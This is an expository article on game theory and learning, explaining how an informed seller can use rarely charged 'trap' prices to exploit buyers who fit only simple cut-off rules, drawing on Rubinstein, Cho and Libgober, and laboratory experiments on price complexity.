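# How a strategic sender can manipulate a classifier that learns from its messages

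## What is the game between an informed sender and a receiver who learns from data?

A buyer who cannot judge the quality of a good can still study past sales and learn which prices tended to go with a good purchase. The seller who sets those prices knows the quality each time and may also know how the buyer learns, which gives the seller a reason to choose prices partly to influence what the buyer concludes from them. The theory of this situation combines machine learning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. It starts from the result that a seller can steer a buyer who fits only simple rules to the data, even if the buyer has unlimited data and always picks the best rule available.

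Rubinstein (1991), in *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model*, described the mechanism before anyone connected it with machine learning. The paper studies a monopolist whose customers differ in how finely they can tell prices apart, and it appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* as Rubinstein (1993). Much later, Cho and Libgober (2021), in *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference*, rebuilt the problem around an algorithm that learns from past transactions and called the result an algorithm game.

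### States, messages and rules

The sender (here the seller) knows a fact, called the state, that the receiver (here the buyer) must act without knowing. Suppose the good is worth 10 to a buyer in state H and 4 in state L, and each state occurs half the time. The sender sees the state and picks a message, which in this market is the price. In other settings that Cho and Libgober study, the message is the insurance terms a shipping company proposes or the amount of education a worker chooses.

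A messaging strategy is the sender's rule, possibly random, for choosing a message in each state. Write $\sigma(p\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the sender chooses price $p$ in state $\theta$. A price carries information only through this strategy. For example, buying at a price of 6 gains the buyer 4 each time if the seller charges 6 only in H, but loses 2 each time if the seller charges 6 only in L. Suppose the seller always charges 6 in L and charges it in a fraction $x$ of the H periods. By Bayes' rule, the chance of H given a price of 6 is $x/(1+x)$. At that price, the good is worth about 6.57 on average if $x=3/4$, so the buyer should buy it, but only 5.20 if $x=1/4$, so the buyer should not.

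The rational response is the action that is best on average given both the message and the strategy behind it:

$$y^R(\sigma,p)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} v(\theta,p,a)\,P(\theta\mid p),\qquad P(\theta\mid p)=\frac{\sigma(p\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\sigma(p\mid\theta')\,\pi(\theta')}.$$

Here $v$ is the receiver's payoff from action $a$, and $\pi$ is the prior, the probability of each state before any message arrives. To compute this expression, a receiver must know the prior and the sender's strategy exactly. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) gives this requirement as a reason to study receivers who learn instead. Often nobody outside the seller's firm knows these things. For example, *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points out that search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, the minimum bids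 that can win advertisers space beside search results.

So the receiver turns to data. A classifier is a rule that assigns an action to every message, for example "buy at any price below 5, otherwise don't". The hypothesis class, written $\mathcal H$, is the fixed set of classifiers that the receiver is able to fit. Fitting means choosing the member of the class that agrees best with the past:

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{p} d(p)\,\mathbf 1[h(p)=y(p)].$$

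In this expression $y(p)$ is the label, the action that was right at price $p$, and $d(p)$ is the weight on that price. The weight can reflect how often the price occurs or how large the loss from a mistake there would be. The algorithm has to estimate each label from the average outcome at that price, because past sales do not record the labels. With $x=3/4$ in the example above, buying at 6 is right on average, but a buyer who pays 6 in state L loses 2 on that sale.

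Rubinstein argues that the class is small because an offer is rarely a single number. It comes with product characteristics, payment arrangements and warranties, and people differ in how well they can reduce the list to a price. Cho and Libgober give a computational reason. Searching a very large set of rules for the best fit may be too demanding, and the designer has to specify the set in advance. Even with only ten possible prices and two actions, there are 1,024 classifiers. Only 20 are cut-off rules, which take one action below a single threshold and the other above it (counting "always buy" and "never buy").

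Rubinstein's buyers read the seller's announced policy, rather than learning from data, and work out the best rule they are capable of following. Cho and Libgober replace the announcement with a history of transactions. In the long run this makes less difference than one might expect, because a long enough history reveals the policy, and buyers are still limited in the class of rules they can follow.

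### The order of play

In Cho and Libgober's algorithm game, nature first draws the prior $\pi$ from a set of possible priors. The sender sees the prior and commits to a messaging strategy. The receiver, or a platform designing software for the receiver, commits to an algorithm without seeing the prior. These two choices are formally simultaneous, and in equilibrium each is a best reply to the other, which is the sense in which the seller, as sender, "knows how the buyer learns".

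The game then repeats. In each period, nature draws a new state, the sender's strategy produces a message, and the algorithm uses the data collected so far to produce a classifier, which determines the action. At the end of the period, the algorithm adds to its data the message and what each action would have earned. A buyer who declined therefore still learns how the purchase would have turned out. When that information is missing, Cho and Libgober suggest that the algorithm could experiment to recover it.

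Each side cares about its average payoff over an endless run of periods, for the sender

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf E\,u(\theta_t,p_t,a_t),$$

where $u$ is the sender's payoff. Mistakes made while the algorithm is still learning wash out of this average, however many there are in the first thousand periods. What counts is the rule on which the algorithm settles.

Commitment means that the sender chooses its strategy once and cannot depart from it after seeing the state, even when it would gain by doing so. Suppose buyers accept a price of 9 because the seller's policy is to charge 9 only in state H. In state L, the seller would then want to charge 9 for a good worth 4. Rubinstein acknowledges this temptation in *Choosing What to Know*, a chapter of his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, but rules it out, suggesting that a seller might commit itself through a contract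 with a retailer.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Learning theory normally assumes that a fixed process generates the data. The learner fits a rule to a sample, and with enough examples the rule does about as well on new cases as on old ones. In the algorithm game, however, the pair (state, price) occurs with frequency $\pi(\theta)\,\sigma(p\mid\theta)$, where nature determines the probability $\pi(\theta)$ of each state and the sender chooses the probability $\sigma(p\mid\theta)$ of each price in that state.

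Once the sender has committed, every period is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the algorithm can find the best rule in its class. But even that rule may be a poor one. A designer can ordinarily choose a class that suits the problem, whereas here the sender chooses the problem knowing the class.

It is also not enough for the class to contain the right response to the strategy the receiver expects. Cho and Libgober explain that the rational response to the sender's equilibrium strategy may be a simple cut-off rule that the receiver can fit, but the sender can still switch to another strategy whose rational response lies outside the class. They call the resulting misspecification (the gap between the rules the receiver can fit and the rule it needs) endogenous because the sender's choice creates it.

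Data can depend on behaviour in this way without anyone trying to mislead. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026), every player in a game relies on a model fitted to a noisy sample of how the others behave. In one example, two players would both gain by acting together in one of two states, and an ordinary equilibrium exists in which they always do so. With sufficiently noisy samples, each acts at most a quarter of the time in that state, because the noise discourages action and the inaction then enters everyone's data. Unlike the sender in the algorithm game, neither player designs the data.

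### A market with 100 buyers

To measure the gain from manipulation, we need to know what the seller could earn without it. This example keeps the two equally likely states and the values of 10 and 4, and adds 100 buyers who each want one unit. Production costs nothing in state L. In state H, the first 50 units cost 6 each and each additional unit costs 15. These numbers fit the market in Rubinstein's working paper, where the costs represent what the seller could have earned by selling the units elsewhere.

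A buyer purchases only if the expected gain is strictly positive, and the seller must serve everyone who accepts the posted price. The second rule creates a problem in state H, where the seller would like to sell 50 units at just under 10, earning nearly 4 on each. Fully rational buyers with the same information all make the same decision, so either nobody buys or all 100 do. Supplying all 100 costs $50\times6+50\times15=1{,}050$, but the buyers will pay at most 1,000 in total.

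A simple policy earns almost 200 per period: charge just under 4 in state L, where everyone buys, and more than 10 in state H, where nobody does. That gives nearly 400 half the time and nothing otherwise. Could a cleverer policy, perhaps a random one, do better? Rubinstein shows that it could not. Take any price $p$ that the seller sometimes charges and that rational buyers accept. They accept only if the price is below the average value of the good given that price, and this caps the revenue. The cost of serving everyone in state H is known. So the seller's expected profit when charging $p$ satisfies

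$$\text{profit}(p)\ \le\ 100\,\bigl[10\,P(H\mid p)+4\,P(L\mid p)\bigr]-1{,}050\,P(H\mid p)\ =\ 400\,P(L\mid p)-50\,P(H\mid p)\ \le\ 400\,P(L\mid p).$$

The seller earns nothing at prices that buyers refuse. Averaged over all the prices the seller uses, total profit is at most $400\times\tfrac12=200$. In general, the bound is the probability of state L times the number of buyers times the value of the good in L.

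The obvious alternatives do worse because of the term $-50\,P(H\mid p)$. If the seller hides the state by charging just under 7 in both, everyone buys, and profit is about 700 in L and $-350$ in H, or 175 on average. If the seller reveals the state by charging just under 4 in L and just under 10 in H, profit is about 400 in L and $-50$ in H, again 175 on average. In both cases, sales to rational buyers in state H lower the average profit.

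The argument assumes only that buyers respond rationally to the strategy the seller actually follows, so a seller who cannot commit to a strategy also cannot get more than 200 from such buyers. The outcome is still wasteful, because in state H the first 50 units would cost 6 each to produce and be worth 10 each to their buyers, but nobody produces them.

Cho and Libgober, like Rubinstein in his book, use a variant in which the cost in state H depends on who buys rather than how many buy. The bound still holds, because the proof requires only that serving everybody in H loses money. To exceed 200, the seller needs some buyers to purchase in state H and others not to, even though all of them face the same price. The seller can achieve this with a rarely used "trap" price if buyers differ in the rules they can fit.

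### Who moves first, and who can adapt

So far, the sender has fixed its strategy in advance, as when the seller sets a policy and the buyer's rule adjusts to it. In the algorithm game, the receiver also commits, but to a procedure that produces a classifier from the data, so the classifier still depends on the sender.

The game changes if the sender can vary its strategy while the receiver learns. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who changes the terms of sale from round to round, facing a buyer whose algorithm keeps regret low. Regret is how much more the buyer would have earned with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Against many standard low-regret algorithms, the seller can collect nearly the full value of the good by giving it away early and charging high prices later. The seller can set this whole schedule before the first round. By the later rounds, the buyer's old data describe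 terms that no longer apply, which cannot happen when the sender's strategy is fixed.

A receiver can also go first by publishing a rule and leaving it in place. Research on strategic classification, the study of people who adjust their behaviour to a known decision rule, usually starts from this setup. For example, a bank announces that it lends based on credit scores, and applicants open extra credit cards to raise theirs. Here the informed side adapts to the rule, and the receiver can anticipate this when choosing it.

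Whether a real receiver leads or follows may depend more on speed than on announcements. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the slower party effectively moves first, because the faster one can settle into a best reply before the slower one changes anything. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write their emails around it. If the filter's operator retrains it every few hours and the spammers revise their emails once a week, the spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will change after training on those emails. Zrnic and colleagues take another example from Möhlmann and Zalmanson, in which ride-hailing drivers logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen. By this reasoning, a buyer who refits every night follows a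 seller who revises its price policy once a year. To lead, the buyer would have to keep a rule in place long enough for the seller to adjust to it.

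## How does a seller exploit buyers who can use only one cut-off price?

Rubinstein shows how the seller can split its customers in state H even though they all value the good equally and start with the same beliefs about the state. The method works because some customers can follow finer rules than others.

Suppose 60 buyers can use one cut-off price and 40 can use two. Buyers with one cut-off can follow only rules like "buy below 5" or "buy above 8". Buyers with two can also buy only between two prices, or only outside that range.

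The seller first announces its policy, which is a lottery over prices for each state. Each buyer then decides where to put the cut-offs and what to do in each range. After that, nature draws the state and the lottery for that state produces a price. The buyer learns only which range the price falls in, so a buyer whose only cut-off is at 5 cannot tell a price of 7 from a price of 9.9.

### The trap price

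Suppose the seller announces this pricing policy. In state H, where the good is worth 10, the price is always 9.9. In state L, where it is worth 4, the price is 3.6 with probability 0.95 and 7 with probability 0.05. The buyer gains 0.4 by buying at 3.6 and 0.1 by buying at 9.9, but loses 3 by buying at 7, because the seller charges 7 only in state L. Here 7 is a trap price, which is a rarely used price at which the buyer loses by buying, placed between two prices at which the buyer gains.

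Since each state occurs half the time, the price is 3.6 in 47.5% of periods, 7 in 2.5% and 9.9 in 50%. The average gain per period from each rule is then:

| Rule | Buys at | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy below 5 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| Always buy | 3.6, 7 and 9.9 | 0.165 |
| Buy below 8 | 3.6 and 7 | 0.115 |
| Buy above 8 | 9.9 | 0.05 |
| Never buy | none | 0 |
| Buy above 5 | 7 and 9.9 | −0.025 |
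| Buy below 5 and above 8 (needs two cut-offs) | 3.6 and 9.9 | 0.24 |

A buyer can respond to the three prices in eight ways, and a single cut-off can produce six of them. The other two are buying only at 7, which nobody would want to do, and buying at 3.6 and 9.9 but not at 7, which is the rational response. The 40 buyers who can use two cut-offs choose the rational response, and the other 60 settle for buying only when the price is below 5.

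The 60 choose correctly given what they can perceive. A buyer with a cut-off at 5 cannot tell apart the prices above it. When the price is above 5, the good is worth about 9.71 on average but the price averages about 9.76, so declining is right on average, even though in 20 out of 21 such cases the price is 9.9 and buying would have gained 0.1. A cut-off at 8 would separate 9.9 from the trap but put the trap in the same range as 3.6.

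For the seller, all 100 buyers purchase at 3.6, nobody purchases at 7, and only the 40 purchase at 9.9, where each unit costs 6 to supply. Expected profit per period is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.95\times 100\times 3.6)+\tfrac12\,\bigl(40\times(9.9-6)\bigr)=171+78=249,$$

compared with at most 200 from fully rational buyers.

### When the trap works

Write $v_H$ and $v_L$ for the good's values, $\varepsilon_H$ and $\varepsilon_L$ for the discounts below those values (0.1 and 0.4 here), $m$ for the trap price and $\delta$ for its probability in state L. The trap price must satisfy $v_L<m<v_H-\varepsilon_H$. A one-cut-off buyer could easily avoid a trap above 9.9 by buying only below it. For "buy only at the low price" to be the best rule with one cut-off, two further conditions must hold:

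$$\pi_L(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_L>\pi_H\,\varepsilon_H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_L\,\delta\,(m-v_L)>\pi_H\,\varepsilon_H .$$

The first condition makes the low price more attractive than the high one to a buyer who can have only one of them (0.19 against 0.05 in the example). The second makes the expected loss in the trap larger than the expected gain at the high price (0.075 against 0.05), so buying at every price is not worthwhile. Rubinstein writes the first condition without the factor $1-\delta$, which makes little difference when the trap is rare, and describes the second in words.

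The right-hand side of both conditions is the gain that the seller offers at the high price. If that gain is tiny, a tiny chance of the trap is enough to keep the one-cut-off buyers away, and the discount at the low price can be small too. In the example, a trap at 7 has to occur in more than one L period in 30. Suppose instead that the seller charges 9.999 in H, and in L charges 3.99 except for one period in a thousand, when it charges 7. Both conditions still hold, and profit rises to about 279.3. As the discounts and the trap's probability shrink further, profit approaches

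$$\pi_L N v_L+\pi_H N_2\,(v_H-c_H)=\tfrac12\times 400+\tfrac12\times 40\times 4=280,$$

where $N$ is the number of buyers, $N_2$ the number who can use two cut-offs and $c_H$ the unit cost of the first 50 units in state H. The seller never quite reaches 280, because buyers need some positive gain to buy at all.

Rubinstein shows that no other policy can earn more. In this example, that is because a buyer can always refuse every offer, so the seller cannot collect more than the total value created by trade. That value is at most 400 in state L. In state H, it is 160 if the 40 buy, 150 if the 60 buy and −50 if everyone buys. The highest possible average across the two states is therefore 280.

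### A small loss for the buyer and a large gain for the seller

Each of the 60 excluded buyers earns 0.19 per period instead of 0.24 because they lack a second cut-off, so together they lose 3 per period. If they had one and the seller kept the same prices, all 100 buyers would buy at 9.9, and the seller would spend 1,050 to supply them for revenue of 990. Its average profit would fall from 249 to 141, so the seller gains 108 from a limitation that costs the buyers 3. With prices of 9.999 and 3.99, each excluded buyer loses only 0.0005 per period.

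This makes the manipulation hard to detect from the buyer's average payoff. Someone checking would find that the buyer was using the best available rule and missing out on little money. Counting wrong decisions would be more informative, because the excluded buyer turns down a worthwhile purchase in every H period, which is half of all periods.

The policy therefore depends on what buyers try to maximise. A one-cut-off buyer who minimised the number of wrong decisions would choose "always buy", which is wrong only 2.5% of the time. That buyer would earn 0.165 instead of 0.19 but would spoil the seller's plan. If all 60 behaved this way, the seller's profit would be 151.5. To keep such buyers out, the seller would have to charge 7 more often than 9.9 and give up many sales at 3.6.

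The seller's extra profit comes from units that the simple policy leaves unproduced in state H, not from the excluded buyers. Under the simple policy that earns nearly 200, the price in L is just under 4 and buyers gain almost nothing, whereas under the trap policy the 100 buyers together gain 21 per period. The seller exploits the 60 excluded buyers in the sense that it relies on their limitation to one cut-off price to keep them from buying those units too.

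### Why the seller needs both kinds of buyer

If all 100 buyers had two cut-offs, the seller would earn 141 at these prices, as above. If all 100 had only one, nobody would buy at 9.9 and the seller would earn 171. Both are less than the 200 it would earn with the simple policy. At these prices, the trap earns more than 200 only if between 15 and 76 of the buyers can use two cut-offs. Profit is highest, at 268.5, when exactly 50 can, because the fifty-first unit in state H costs 15.

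The more capable buyers benefit from the presence of the less capable ones. They earn 0.24 per period because the seller can safely offer them a small gain at 9.9. If every buyer became as capable as they are, the seller would return to the simple policy and buyers would earn almost nothing.

The model assumes that the seller must serve everyone who accepts its price. If it could ration sales to 50 units in state H, it would earn nearly 300 without any trap. Rubinstein acknowledges that the model's economic relevance depends on institutional reasons that prevent the seller from refusing local customers at the local price.

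### Keeping to the policy

The trap also depends on the seller's commitment to its policy. Suppose the buyers have already fixed their rules and the state turns out to be L. The 60 buyers have one cut-off, at 5, and the other 40 have two, at 5 and 8. Charging 3.6 brings in 360, while charging 7, as the lottery sometimes requires, brings in nothing. Charging 9.9 would bring in 396, because the 40 would take the price as a sign of state H. They would even buy at 20, because they have no third cut-off that would let them refuse it.

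Rubinstein distinguishes the announced lottery from an ordinary mixed strategy, in which a player randomises among options that are equally good for it. Once the seller knows that the state is L, it is far from indifferent between 3.6 and 7. It wants the lottery as a whole because the lottery affects which rules buyers choose beforehand.

If buyers keep revising their rules, repeated sales might give the seller some reason to keep charging 7 even without a contract. If it quietly stopped, it would gain 9 per period at first. But once the one-cut-off buyers noticed, "always buy" would become their best rule, and the seller's profit would fall to 150.

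Experiments suggest that people respond to commitment of this kind. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran a laboratory game in which they varied how far a sender could commit to a communication strategy and whether its messages were verifiable. Theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects on how much information is conveyed, depending on whether messages are verifiable. The results generally supported the strategic reasoning behind this prediction. Their games concern communication in general and do not include a trap price.

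### Can such limited buyers solve such a hard problem?

A one-cut-off buyer who works out the table above knows that 9.9 is a good price and 7 is a bad one. It seems odd that this buyer can compare the average gains from six rules but can't act on that knowledge. Rubinstein concedes the point in the working paper, where he remarks that models of bounded rationality often restrict people in one respect while demanding more of them in another. His buyers always choose the best rule available to them, even though every rule gives them only a rough perception of prices.

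*Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Friedman's (1998) review of Rubinstein's book of the same name, raises this objection to the book's models generally. They tend to be more complicated than the fully rational models they replace, so it is unclear how people of limited ability could cope with them. According to Friedman, Rubinstein's suggested answer is that the limits apply to everyday routines, but people choose those routines very carefully. A shopper might think hard once about what counts as a good price, then follow that habit without thinking about it again. Friedman was not convinced, and thought it more plausible that people learn their routines or that the routines evolve.

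The model also assumes that the seller announces its policy to buyers, which rarely happens in practice. Because everyone knows the policy, all fully rational buyers must draw the same conclusion from a given price, so any difference in what buyers do must come from their ability to process prices. Without the announcement, it would be hard to tell whether the excluded buyers were limited in this ability or merely uninformed.

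Learning from past sales, as in Cho and Libgober's later game, largely answers both objections. A buyer can use an algorithm to find the best cut-off by trial, without understanding why it is best. But the buyer can't learn to avoid the trap until it appears in the data. If the trap occurs in 2.5% of periods, a buyer with 40 past observations has about a 36% chance of never having seen a price of 7, and in that case would conclude that buying at every price is best. In the policy that earns 279.3, the trap appears about once in 2,000 periods. The seller can approach 280 against buyers who know the policy or have very long records, but against buyers with short records it needs a more frequent trap and so makes fewer sales.

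Another complaint is that the restriction to one or two cut-offs is arbitrary. Rubinstein calls the model's ingredients "admittedly arbitrary" and claims only to clarify the logic of an equilibrium among people who reason differently. In a later survey, *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2018), he replies to this kind of criticism that all models make very special assumptions, including those that assume full rationality. But he does ask that the reasoning procedure in a model make sense and bear some relation to what people do.

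The same logic appears with other limitations, so the choice of cut-offs is less worrying. The 1993 paper has a second version in which buyers differ in the calculations they can perform on an offer made up of several prices. The 2018 survey describes a case from Rubinstein's work with Michele Piccione in which a seller exploits differences in how well customers spot patterns over time. Each morning, two customers decide whether to make a trip that costs 3 to a seller whose price they will learn only on arrival. One could buy locally for 6 and the other for 4. With a constant price, the seller can earn at most 3 a day.

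The seller does better by switching between prices of 1 and 5 in a repeating 16-day sequence. The last four prices always determine the next one, but after any three prices, 1 and 5 are equally likely. The customer with the local price of 4 can detect four-day patterns and comes only when the price will be 1. The other can detect only three-day patterns, so expects an average price of 3 and comes every day. The seller earns an average of 3.5 a day. The scheme depends on the less perceptive customer also having the worse alternative. In the 1991 cut-off model, a buyer's ability is unrelated to any other characteristic.

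### Do people complicate their offers on purpose?

Rubinstein's own evidence is a casual observation that real price schedules are often complex. This is weak evidence because a complicated product may need a complicated price. For example, a mobile phone contract with more features will usually have more charges to explain. A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem by holding the product fixed and letting sellers complicate only its description.

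In *Buyer confusion and market prices*, Kalayci and Potters (2011) set up markets with two sellers and two buyers. Each seller could describe the quality of its good through one to five attributes, which the buyer had to weight and add up within 15 seconds. Sellers often used extra attributes, which cost them nothing and did not change the good's value. Buyers made the wrong choice about 30% of the time, and more often when at least one seller used several attributes. Prices were also higher when the goods had more attributes.

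That last result could have a cause other than sellers exploiting buyers' mistakes. For example, choosing attributes might have distracted sellers from setting the right price. Kalayci and Potters therefore ran the same market with computerised buyers who always chose the better offer. Prices no longer rose with the number of attributes, and sellers earned 12 points less per period than with human buyers. Human buyers lost only about 6% of the best available payoff on average through their mistakes. As in Rubinstein's model, the direct loss from buyers' limited ability was small compared with what that limit allowed sellers to do, although here sellers used it to charge everyone more.

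A later experiment at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau varied complexity over a much wider range. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) reports results from 216 participants at Gettysburg College, who took turns as buyers and sellers. Each market again had two buyers and two sellers. The sellers offered identical objects that cost them 100 tokens to supply and were worth 800 tokens to a buyer, so standard theory predicts prices of 100 to 102. Depending on the treatment, a seller stated its price as one number or could split it into up to 8 or up to 16 parts, which buyers had to add up themselves. A mistake meant buying the more expensive object.

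| | One price | Up to 8 parts | Up to 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer mistakes | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Average price asked (tokens) | 180.8 | 266.1 | 292.5 |
| Average price paid (tokens) | 159.4 | 236.4 | 271.9 |

The seller's margin over cost on an average sale almost triples between the first and last columns, from about 59 to 172 tokens. The price figures use only the first treatment in each session, because sellers tended to carry their prices over from one treatment to the next. After every round, participants saw both sellers' total prices, so buyers could find out that they had overpaid.

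Competition reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a further experiment, buyers paid about 69% more in complex markets than in simple ones when there were two sellers, and about 38% more when there were four. Buyers made more mistakes with four sellers than with two (20.1% against 9.9%). Beckett's estimates suggest that a rival need not bring the price down, because when one seller charges little, the other can profit most by charging more and making its price hard to add up. In an earlier experiment, Kalayci (2015, *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*) let sellers choose tariffs with one, two or three parts. Sellers with high prices chose high complexity more often, though Beckett describes the evidence for this pattern as limited.

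These market experiments leave out an important part of Rubinstein's story, the hidden state that a price might reveal. In Beckett's markets, buyers can infer nothing from the price except how much they will pay. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) comes closer to Rubinstein's story. In each round of the experiment, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. After each round, both learned the true number, how complex the sender had chosen to make the report, and the guess.

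Senders used more than five numbers over half the time. With experience, they tended to report secrets of 8 or more simply and to hide secrets of 3 or less in reports of at least 15 numbers. For secrets in between, they used such long reports about a third of the time. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high for low and middling secrets, even in the second half of the session. Jin and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which senders may stay silent, where repeated feedback eventually leads to nearly full disclosure as receivers learn to treat silence as bad news.

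To find out why receivers did not learn to discount complicated reports in the same way, Jin and colleagues measured how accurately people added such lists when no sender was involved, and used the results in a model of the receivers' guesses. Arithmetic errors could not explain the guesses if receivers understood both the senders' behaviour and their own error rate. The model fitted if receivers were either naive about why senders used complexity or overconfident about their arithmetic. When asked, receivers knew that complexity tended to hide low numbers but overestimated their own ability, so the 2018 version of the paper favours overconfidence. The journal version, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), leaves both explanations open.

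Either explanation makes these receivers different from Rubinstein's excluded buyers, who know both the seller's policy and their own limits and never overpay on average. The experiments support his premise that informed parties will complicate a message when their readers' limits make this profitable. They do not test the trap price. To test it, an experimenter would need to restrict some buyers to a single cut-off and see whether sellers discover that an occasional price of 7 stops those buyers from buying at 9.9.

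## Does a larger class of decision rules stop the manipulation?

The 60 excluded buyers turn down 9.9 because a single cut-off cannot separate 3.6 and 9.9 from the trap at 7. Giving each of them a second cut-off would ruin the scheme. Cho and Libgober accept that a larger class of decision rules blocks this particular scheme, but they argue that a slightly more elaborate scheme can replace it.

### A rule that buyers need but never use

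The seller's best policy against rational buyers is the simple one, which sells only in state L at just under 4. The rational response is to buy below a cut-off such as 5, and a buyer with one cut-off can follow that rule. A designer who checked only that the class contained the right response to this policy would miss a problem. Against a mixed group of buyers, the seller earns more with the trap policy, and the rational response to that policy needs two cut-offs.

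Proposition 5.12 in Cho and Libgober's paper gives conditions under which a switch of this kind works outside Rubinstein's market. The receiver either accepts or rejects, and there are two states. In words, the conditions are:

- In state L, the sender's favourite outcome is that the receiver accepts a certain low price.
- In state H, the sender's favourite outcome is that the receiver rejects a certain higher price.
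- In state H, the receiver is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that higher price.
- In state L, the receiver is at least willing to accept the low price.
- In both states, the receiver's gain from accepting falls as the price rises.

The proposition as printed states that the receiver's gain from accepting rises with the price, but the proof works only if the gain falls as the price rises. The proof sets the trap at a price above the low price and requires that accepting it be a loss in state L. If the gain rose with the price, a receiver willing to accept the low price would be even more willing to accept the trap. In Rubinstein's market, the gain is the value of the good minus the price, so it falls as the price rises.

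The condition describes the customers the seller would rather not serve. In Cho and Libgober's version of the market, each of these customers costs more than 10 to supply in state H, while the others cost less. The seller therefore wants a high price that some customers accept and others reject.

Under these conditions, the sender can get as close as it likes to its favourite outcome in both states, even where a rational receiver would prevent this. The proof uses the three prices of the trap policy, but with a more frequent trap than the scheme needs. With prices of 3.6, 7 and 9.9, the proof's inequalities require the seller to charge 7 in between 11.8% and 75% of L periods, although anything above one in 30 is enough. The stricter limit ensures that a buyer who accepts both 3.6 and 7 loses money overall, but the scheme works as long as the buyer loses more by accepting 7 than it gains by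 accepting 9.9. The difference stops mattering as the seller shrinks its discounts.

Learning from data does not protect the receiver, because an algorithm that looks for the best single cut-off eventually settles on one between the low price and the trap.

Economists usually model misspecification by having the decision maker start with a mistaken list of possible explanations, which is mistaken whatever anyone else does. Here the seller's choice of policy determines whether the class of rules is adequate, so the receiver needs some rules purely as a deterrent. If all 100 buyers had a second cut-off, the seller would keep to the simple policy, and the buyers would never need the second cut-off. Someone who studied their purchases would find that one cut-off explained all of them, and might remove the other to save computing time. If they removed it for 60 of the buyers, the trap would become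 profitable for the seller again.

Making the class smaller does not help in this market either. Suppose the 60 buyers could choose only between "buy below 5" and "never buy". The seller could then charge just under 4 in L and just under 10 in H, and earn nearly 280 without a trap. The seller needs the trap only because buyers who can choose any cut-off could otherwise switch to "always buy". A designer who writes one program for many products also has to allow many cut-offs, because a good might be worth 4 or 40 in the bad state.

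### Adding more cut-offs

Cho and Libgober claim that once buyers have two cut-offs, the seller can find a policy whose rational response needs three, and that similar exploitation is possible for any finite number of cut-offs, but they give no proof. The following construction uses the same idea to show how the claim can hold, though it is not theirs.

The seller replaces the single high price with several prices close together and puts a trap just below each one. With three high prices, the policy might look like this:

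| Price | State | Share of all periods | Average gain per period from buying at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.60 | L | 47.5% | 0.190 |
| 9.87 (trap) | L | 0.83% | −0.049 |
| 9.88 | H | 16.7% | 0.020 |
| 9.89 (trap) | L | 0.83% | −0.049 |
| 9.90 | H | 16.7% | 0.017 |
| 9.91 (trap) | L | 0.83% | −0.049 |
| 9.92 | H | 16.7% | 0.013 |

The right action changes six times down the table, so a buyer needs six cut-offs to follow it. A buyer with two can buy at 3.60, stop, and start again once. The best place to start again is just above 9.91, which adds only the price 9.92. Starting just above 9.89 would also add 9.90, which gains 0.017, and the trap at 9.91, which loses 0.049.

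Suppose 60 buyers have two cut-offs and the other 40 have six. In state H, the 40 always buy, while the 60 buy only when the price is 9.92. The seller earns about 213 per period, compared with 141 from a single high price. If all 100 buyers had two cut-offs, the seller would earn only about 161 from these prices.

Now let there be $M$ high prices, each equally likely in state H, and let the less capable buyers have $k$ cut-offs. These cut-offs divide the possible prices into at most $k+1$ ranges, and a buyer who makes full use of them alternates between buying and not buying. One buying range covers the low price. That leaves at most $\lceil (k-1)/2\rceil$ others, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. It pays to have only one high price in each of these ranges, because stretching a range to reach the next one would let in a trap that costs more than the extra high price yields.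 So the share of high prices that the buyer accepts is at most

$$\frac{\lceil (k-1)/2\rceil}{M},$$

which shrinks towards zero as the seller adds more of them. (The low price must also be worth more to the buyer than any one of the high prices. Otherwise a buyer with an odd number of cut-offs might give it up to gain another high price.)

The seller does not have to set traps more often overall. With $M$ high prices, each one occurs $1/M$ as often and offers the buyer $1/M$ of the gain, so a trap that is $1/M$ as frequent can outweigh it. A total of 5% of L periods is enough however many traps there are. If the high prices average 9.9 and the other 40 buyers have all the cut-offs they need, the seller's profit is about

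$$249-108\times\frac{\lceil (k-1)/2\rceil}{M}$$

in the worst case for the seller, which is that all 60 accept the same high prices. The next table gives the number of high prices needed to earn more than the 200 available from rational buyers.

| Cut-offs available to the 60 buyers | High prices they accept, at most | High prices the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
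| 100 | 50 | 111 |

This scheme works only if the seller has enough prices to choose from. If only ten are possible, nine cut-offs produce all 1,024 classifiers, and the scheme can no longer harm the buyer. In whole cents, there are 640 prices from 3.60 to 9.99, so 639 cut-offs would be enough to stop it. The claim about any finite number of cut-offs is therefore best read as meaning that, whatever number the designer fixes, there is a market with enough prices for the scheme to work.

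The manipulation also works only if the number of cut-offs stays fixed. A buyer who kept adding cut-offs as its records grew would eventually have enough to match any policy that uses finitely many prices. The seller's early gains would then stop mattering, because its payoff is a long-run average. This seems to me the most obvious reply to Cho and Libgober's argument, and it works in their setting if the buyer has enough data and computing power.

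### Offers with more than one part

A larger class of decision rules does not necessarily stop the manipulation. In the second version of Rubinstein's model, buyers can choose from infinitely many rules, with as many cut-offs as they like on each part of an offer. The seller can still exclude them with just four different offers.

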